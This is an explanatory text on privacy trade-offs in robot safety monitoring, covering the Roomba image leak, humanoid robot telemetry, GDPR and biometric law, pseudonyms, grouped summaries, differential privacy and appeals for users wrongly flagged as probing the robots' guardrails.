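In 2020, gig workers in Venezuela labelled objects in pictures that test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum had taken inside people's homes. The vacuums were running in North America, Europe and Asia, according to Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*. The workers shared at least 15 of the pictures in social media groups, including one of a child and one of a woman on the toilet. The leak became public in December 2022. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) examined what the testers had signed.

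iRobot said that everyone involved was a paid data collector or an employee who had consented. Its general test agreement allowed the company to use images for machine learning and promised that it would vet its contractors. But the agreements that testers shared with MIT Technology Review never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the pictures. A spokesperson said that tests designed to collect pictures for labelling had additional terms.

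One tester had assumed the recordings were "only for internal validation if there was an issue". Near-miss records have a similar purpose, and the tester's assumption suggests that people may accept a recording for one use but feel betrayed by another. The agreement also made one person responsible for everybody's privacy by encouraging testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot operated. A family might manage that while a robot vacuums for an hour, but not when a humanoid is in the kitchen all day.

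The people who leaked the pictures had permission to see them, so encrypting the upload wouldn't have prevented the leak. Reviewers on a monitoring team could likewise leak what they are allowed to see. In the invented fleet of 10,000 robots, the guardrail raised 8,350 false alarms a day. If each came with a clip, reviewers would see that many scenes a day of people who had done nothing wrong. Blurring faces before review, sending fewer clips and keeping the work away from subcontractors would reduce the risk.

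iRobot ended its contract with the labelling company and said it had notified the people in the 15 pictures. It didn't answer when asked whether it would notify other participants, whose pictures the same workers might have seen. The leak has an entry in the monitor that also lists robots' kicks and falls, OECD's *Roomba Test Robot Captures Private Images, Leading to Global Privacy Breach* (2022).

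### What the Unitree G1 sent

In September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre reported in *Cybersecurity AI* that Unitree's G1 humanoid was sending data to outside servers without notifying its operator. They captured ten minutes of this data inside the robot, just before the robot encrypted it. Every five minutes, the robot sent about 4.6 kilobytes covering the battery's condition, the robot's orientation, the force and temperature at every joint, and which services were on. The servers were in China, according to the longer report on the same robot, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025).

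None of the captured data contained pictures or sound. The researchers found software on the robot that could stream both, but wrote that their inspection was too limited to confirm such surveillance. Later accounts left out this caveat. A caption in Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* states that researchers found the G1 transmitting audio and video, although the article's text says only that the stream potentially included them. Recorded Future sells security intelligence and the first team's company sells robot security, so both benefit when people are alarmed about these risks.

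A message of 4.6 kilobytes every 300 seconds averages about 120 bits a second, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report 1.03 megabits a second for the same connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The higher figure may reflect a brief burst or traffic that they didn't decode. A longer capture of everything the robot sends would resolve the discrepancy.

The evidence is stronger for a weakness on the local network. The G1 sends camera, microphone and lidar data between its components without encryption, so someone on the same network can intercept it. The researchers told Unitree about their findings before publishing them.

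Even the confirmed messages would let someone infer some things about people. At 288 messages a day, joint forces show when the robot is working and when it is carrying something heavy. A near-miss monitor needs much the same data. Collecting it would be defensible if people knew about it, it had a stated purpose, and somebody could object.

### What makers say they collect

1X has been unusually open about the access its staff can have to homes through NEO, its humanoid robot. During a scheduled chore session, an employee at the company's California headquarters sees through the robot's cameras and hears through its microphones, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. The operator can't take control without the owner's approval. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* (2025) describes other safeguards: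 owners can mark areas where the operator may not send the robot, the company can blur people in the picture, and lights on the robot's head change colour while an operator is active.

Only the owner has these controls. A babysitter may notice the coloured lights without knowing what they mean, and can't approve or refuse a session. Blurring also creates a physical risk, because an operator may not notice that a blurred child is reaching for a pan. A safety function that uses unblurred images could compensate for this if it runs on the robot and doesn't send the images to anyone.

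Bernt Børnich, who runs 1X, calls the arrangement a social contract: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." The Jerusalem Post reports that he said people who pre-ordered NEO would have to agree to let operators look into their homes. According to TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers*, 1X says in its FAQ that it uses data from real tasks to improve capability and safety, doesn't sell the data or build profiles from them, and lets people opt out of helping to improve the robot.

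It is harder to find out how long 1X keeps the recordings. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) refer buyers to its *Privacy Policy* (2025), which covers the company's website. The policy discusses cookies and payment details but not NEO's cameras, microphones or operators, and it sets no fixed retention period.

Boston Dynamics is more specific about Spot, a robot dog that mostly works on industrial sites. Its *Spot Privacy Notice*, updated in January 2026, separates performance metrics from service logs. Performance metrics go to the company automatically and include collisions and falls, but not images, audio or detailed 3D scans. Service logs can include images and audio, and the customer decides whether to send them. The company deletes service logs six months after upload if it no longer needs them for support or improvements.

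This is a good model for recording near misses, since the company can count falls across its fleet without seeing anybody. But the metrics include how the points on the robot's map connect, which reveals something about the building. The customer can read the metrics but not the encrypted service logs. The administrator controls the setting that turns off image logging, so a worker who appears in the pictures has to rely on the employer to use it.

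### Data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to companies that handle information about identifiable people. It exempts a family's purely personal use of its own robot, but not the manufacturer that receives the family's data. In the 2014 *Ryneš* case, the EU Court of Justice held that the exemption didn't cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath, so a family's robot that films the street while taking out the rubbish might not be covered either.

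A company needs one of six legal grounds to use the data. Consent works for an owner who has a real choice, but a passer-by hasn't been asked and an employee can rarely refuse a boss freely. Another ground covers records that a law requires, such as the safety logs under the EU's machinery rules, but only as far as that law goes. For other monitoring, most operators would probably rely on "legitimate interests", which involves three premises:

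1. The operator has a genuine and lawful interest, such as preventing burns.
2. It needs these particular data to pursue that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh it.

Recording the distance between the pan and Ana passes the test easily. A month of continuous kitchen audio would probably fail the second premise, because a rolling buffer can save only the relevant half-minute. The GDPR's minimisation rule leads to the same result, since it limits the data to what the purpose requires. Its purpose rule requires the operator to state that purpose in advance. "Improving our services" would be too vague for Ana to know what may happen to her picture.

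Before starting high-risk processing of personal data, the company must carry out a data protection impact assessment, which describes the processing, why it is necessary, the risks to people and how the company will address them. A robot that films children at home or follows shoppers through a mall would very probably need one. The most useful part would be a comparison of designs. If distance measurements alone detect 95% of the near misses that video detects, the company should have to explain why detecting the other 5% justifies filming everybody.

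Health information has stronger protection, and in 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that this protection includes health facts that someone could infer from other data. A log of which pills the robot fetches would therefore need special justification. The same rules apply to biometric data when a company uses them to identify a person. This includes matching a voice to a registered operator, but not ordinary video of a face by itself. A monitor that identifies speakers to link their requests must therefore meet these stricter rules, and will often need the speakers' explicit consent.

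Illinois' biometric law requires written notice and written consent before a company collects scans of face or hand geometry. Oberoi's *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* reports that two customers sued the delivery-robot companies Coco and Serve under this law on 9 October 2026. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* also covers the suits. The customers allege that cameras and lidar measured their faces and hands as they collected their food, and that the robots also scan people on the pavement. They also allege that Coco shares data with OpenAI for AI training and that Serve licenses video and lidar data to others. The suits seek $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

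Both companies deny the allegations. Coco says it has collected no biometric data in Chicago, and Serve says its sensors are for navigation and don't identify anyone. The outcome could also affect near-miss monitoring on other kinds of robots. A robot that measures its distance from a hand has to locate the hand. If a court treated that as a scan of hand geometry, operators in Illinois might need written consent from everyone whose hands their robots locate, and passers-by can't practically give it. If the court instead read the law as covering only measurements that could identify someone, it wouldn't apply to most safety sensors.

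### May the company reuse safety logs?

Under the GDPR, a company that wants to use data for a new purpose must show that it is compatible with the original one, unless the company has fresh consent or a specific law allows the new use. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the purposes are related, what people would expect, how sensitive the data are, what the consequences could be, and what safeguards exist.

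Repairing the guardrail with the three blocked requests about Ana is almost the same purpose they were recorded for. Using the video to teach a VLA to carry pans is further from the original purpose, and the Roomba testers' reaction shows that people may not expect it. A serious argument for allowing it is that real near misses might provide examples of the arm turning back. In Chen and colleagues' *HazardArena* experiments, training on such examples stopped a model from completing hazardous handovers. But those examples were recorded with a mannequin, and an operator could re-enact Ana's near miss the same way, with the measured positions and a pan of cold water.

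Disciplining workers is the hardest use of the records to justify. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after reading private messages on his work account. The European Court of Human Rights found that the Romanian courts hadn't protected his privacy, partly because they hadn't checked whether the company had told him in advance how extensive the monitoring would be. A restaurant that announced its recordings as a safety measure, then used them to warn a cook about his speed, would be in a weak legal position. The EU's AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons, so a manager generally couldn't have the cook's requests scored for anger.

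Fear of punishment also discourages reporting, but a complete ban on using the records for discipline would protect a remote operator who deliberately made a robot swing a pan at someone. Aviation's exception for crimes and deliberate acts would be sensible here too. The organization running the robots should write this exception down before recording begins, and someone other than the line manager should decide whether it applies.

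### Does finding a prober require surveillance?

The conflict between monitoring and privacy can be stated as an argument:

1. A monitor finds probing by linking inputs.
2. Linking requires identifiers.
3. Identifiers enable surveillance.
4. Therefore, a monitor that finds probing enables surveillance.

The first premise is mostly right, although within one conversation the robot can link the inputs itself and then forget them.

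In the example with three restaurant robots, the clustering monitor linked five requests by their meaning, without identifying who sent them. That link is enough for the operator to find and repair the weakness, so the second premise is false as it stands. The operator needs an identifier to tell whether one person sent all five requests, or to suspend somebody.

Even then, the identifier can expire. The operator can replace each account name with a pseudonym

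*p* = *H*(*k*, account),

where *H* is a cryptographic hash and *k* a secret key. The same account gets the same pseudonym until the operator changes the key. Once the operator deletes the old key, nobody can recalculate the old pseudonyms.

Suppose one person sends a single request each day with a suspicion score of 0.30, and the monitor starts a review when a person's total reaches 1.50. With a permanent identifier, the total reaches 1.50 on the fifth day. If the key changes daily, the total never passes 0.30. If the key changes every Monday, someone who starts on Monday reaches 1.50 on Friday, but someone who sends only four requests a week never passes 1.20.

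Overlapping pseudonyms close part of this gap. If each lasts two weeks and a new one starts every week, any seven-day period falls entirely within at least one of them. But each request then has two pseudonyms, and anyone who sees both can link each pseudonym to the next indefinitely. The operator therefore has to store the two sets separately, and someone with access to both could still match them using precise timestamps or identical wording. As a result, expiring pseudonyms protect much better against casual browsing than against a determined insider.

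Alternatively, the monitor can link by device, adding up suspicion for each robot and ignoring who spoke. In a busy shopping centre this reveals little about any individual. In the home of a woman who lives alone, the robot's serial number identifies her as well as her name would, and in a restaurant the staff rota may identify the cook. Device totals also miss somebody who moves between robots, as in the three-robot example, where no robot's total exceeded 0.80.

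A robot's logs can still be used to surveil people after identifiers such as account names are removed, because a voice, a distinctive kitchen or the words "behind Ana" can identify them. Under the GDPR, pseudonymous data remain personal data for a company that can still link the data to a person.

So the conclusion holds only when one patient person spreads ordinary-looking requests over weeks and the operator wants to act against that person. To find dangerous wording, an operator can use short-lived identifiers or none. The operator could start that way and create a longer-lasting identifier only after a cluster reaches review, with a written reason and an end date. The operator would lose the earlier history of some real attackers, and no test on robots has measured how many.

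### How much the robot needs to keep

A G1's depth camera can produce colour images of 1920 by 1080 pixels and depth images of 1280 by 720, both 30 times a second. Uncompressed, at three bytes per colour pixel and two per depth pixel, this comes to about 240 megabytes a second, which would fill the robot's 32 gigabytes of storage in a little over two minutes. Video compressed to the one megabyte a second assumed earlier would fill it in about nine hours. A robot that records continuously must therefore overwrite old video or send it elsewhere.

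The table compares four options for a hypothetical home robot. The robot has people in view for six hours a day, and four times a day a trigger makes it save 30 seconds of recording. A skeleton is a set of 17 points on one person's body, such as the shoulders and wrists, which the robot records ten times a second.

| What the operator keeps | Data per day | Data in 30 days | People's lives on record in 30 days |
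|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous video | 86 GB | 2.6 TB | 180 hours |
| Triggered video | 120 MB | 3.6 GB | Up to one hour |
| Skeletons from the same clips | 245 KB | 7.3 MB | Up to one hour of movement |
| Closest distance, speed and force at each trigger | Under 1 KB | Under 30 KB | 120 moments |

Triggered recording cuts the video by more than 99%, but it keeps the moments when somebody was close to the robot, frightened or falling over. Across 10,000 such robots, the remaining video also adds up to 333 hours a day, so the operator still needs strict rules about who can watch it.

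### What each safeguard loses

| Method | What leaves the robot | What an investigator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring on the robot | A suspicion score and a time | The words, and so any chance to discover that the robot misheard |
| Triggered clips | Video from just before and after an event | Whatever the triggers missed |
| Skeletons | The positions of body parts | Knives, oil, faces and the reason for a movement |
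| Distances | A few numbers | Who or what was there |
| Grouped summaries | Descriptions of large groups of requests | Small groups, including a lone prober |
| Differential privacy | Totals with random noise | Rare events |
| Split access | Encrypted records | Time, because two people have to agree |

Skeletons suit proximity near misses, where the distance from the robot's arm to a person's shoulder matters. They are less useful for a near miss involving a toddler with a kitchen knife, because they leave out the knife. The robot could add a label such as "blade", but an investigator would then have to trust the model that assigned it. A skeleton isn't anonymous either, because people who know someone well may recognise their limp.

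*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic uses grouped summaries to study chatbot conversations without its staff reading them one by one. A model extracts a few features from each conversation, such as its topic. The system groups similar conversations, and a model describes each group while leaving out private details. The system discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and another model checks the descriptions. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the company's rules.

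That result is encouraging for linking requests by meaning. But the minimum group size that protects other people's privacy also hides probers. If the minimum were ten accounts, the five restaurant requests would be dropped before anyone saw a summary. Clio also relies on models to leave out private details, and models make mistakes.

*Urania* (2025) adds a mathematical guarantee to a similar process by using differential privacy. A method has this property, with strength ε, if for any two sets of data that differ by one household, and any possible result,

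P(result with the household) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it).

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, including a household can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely, so the result reveals little about whether that household was in the data. For a count, the operator can achieve this simply by adding random noise. If the operator counts no more than ten refusals from any household, the noise has a standard deviation of about 14.

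The invented fleet normally has about 5,000 refusals a day, and an attacker who added 300 would still stand out. A cluster of five requests wouldn't, because the noise would produce a count of five or more on about 30% of days even in a group with no requests. The privacy guarantee also weakens with repetition. Thirty daily reports with ε = 1 add up to ε = 30 by the simplest accounting, which makes the guarantee almost meaningless. Differential privacy is therefore useful for publishing fleet totals or sharing them with a regulator, but it offers almost no help in investigating one kitchen.

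Split access keeps the detail in a clip but requires two people to unlock it. The robot encrypts the clip with a key *k*. A safety engineer holds a random number *r* of the same length, and a privacy officer holds *k* ⊕ *r*, the bitwise XOR of the two. Neither person can learn anything about the key from their number alone, but they can recover it by combining both. This would have prevented a lone contractor from browsing the Roomba pictures, though not from taking a screenshot of one that the company had asked them to label. In an emergency, it could also delay a warning to other kitchens, so the scores and software versions should stay unencrypted.

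An operator can combine several of these methods. The robot could send scores and distances for every event, encrypt a short clip for the serious ones, and delete the clip after a few weeks unless two people have opened it. This would sometimes destroy a clip that later turned out to matter.

### When the monitor accuses the wrong person

In the earlier calculation, about one flagged user in 250 meant harm. If a reviewer examined all 250, recognised the attacker and cleared 95% of the others, about 12 innocent people would still lose their accounts for every attacker. For someone who uses a wheelchair and relies on the robot to reach things, suspension could mean going without a meal.

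Under the GDPR, if software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the people affected can usually demand human review, give their side and contest the result. A company can't avoid this by having an employee click "approve" on every flag. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on the score. A suspicion score that almost always leads to suspension could also count as an automated decision.

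A notice should tell the user what the operator has restricted, which requests led to the restriction, when they happened and how to appeal. This tells a real prober which requests the monitor flagged, but the operator can show people their own words without revealing the threshold or the other entries in the cluster. The operator can also delay the notice briefly if it has evidence that somebody is about to get hurt.

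Restrictions can be partial. While an appeal is pending, the robot could keep fetching clothes but refuse to handle hot pans and knives. This protects people in the room if the flag was right and inconveniences the user less than a full restriction if it was wrong.

The person who decides the appeal shouldn't be the one who upheld the flag, and needs the audio as well as the transcript. The woman whose accent the speech recogniser misinterpreted was flagged because her transcript was wrong. If the operator had kept only scores to protect her privacy, it would have no evidence to clear her. One solution is to keep encrypted audio of flagged requests until the appeal period ends, and open it if the user consents.

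Shared accounts make it harder to notify the right person. If a nine-year-old's experiments lead to a suspension, the letter goes to her father, who may not know what it refers to. It could also reveal things about another adult in the house that the other adult wouldn't want him to know. A notice about a shared robot should therefore describe the blocked requests in general terms first and give details to the person who can show they made them. In a public place, there may be no way to contact the person. A shop that has only a passer-by's voice would have to identify her before it could write to her, which is a good reason not to put her on a list in the first place.

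If the appeal succeeds, the operator has to correct more than one entry. The accusation may be recorded in the user's account, counted in a cluster's total and repeated in warnings to other companies. The requests may also be labelled as attacks in the guardrail's training data. If they stay there, the next version could learn to treat the woman's phrasing as suspicious and flag other people who speak like her.

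Laws that require a manufacturer to keep certain logs for months or years override a request to delete them during that time. A company may also keep records it needs to defend a legal claim. In either case, it can still remove the label "attacker" immediately and stop using the records for anything else.

Removing a record breaks the hash chain that reveals tampering. To avoid this, an operator can encrypt each personal record with its own key before adding it to the chain, then delete the record by destroying the key. The unreadable data stays in place, so the chain still verifies. This works only if the operator also destroys every backup of the key and every decrypted copy of the record.
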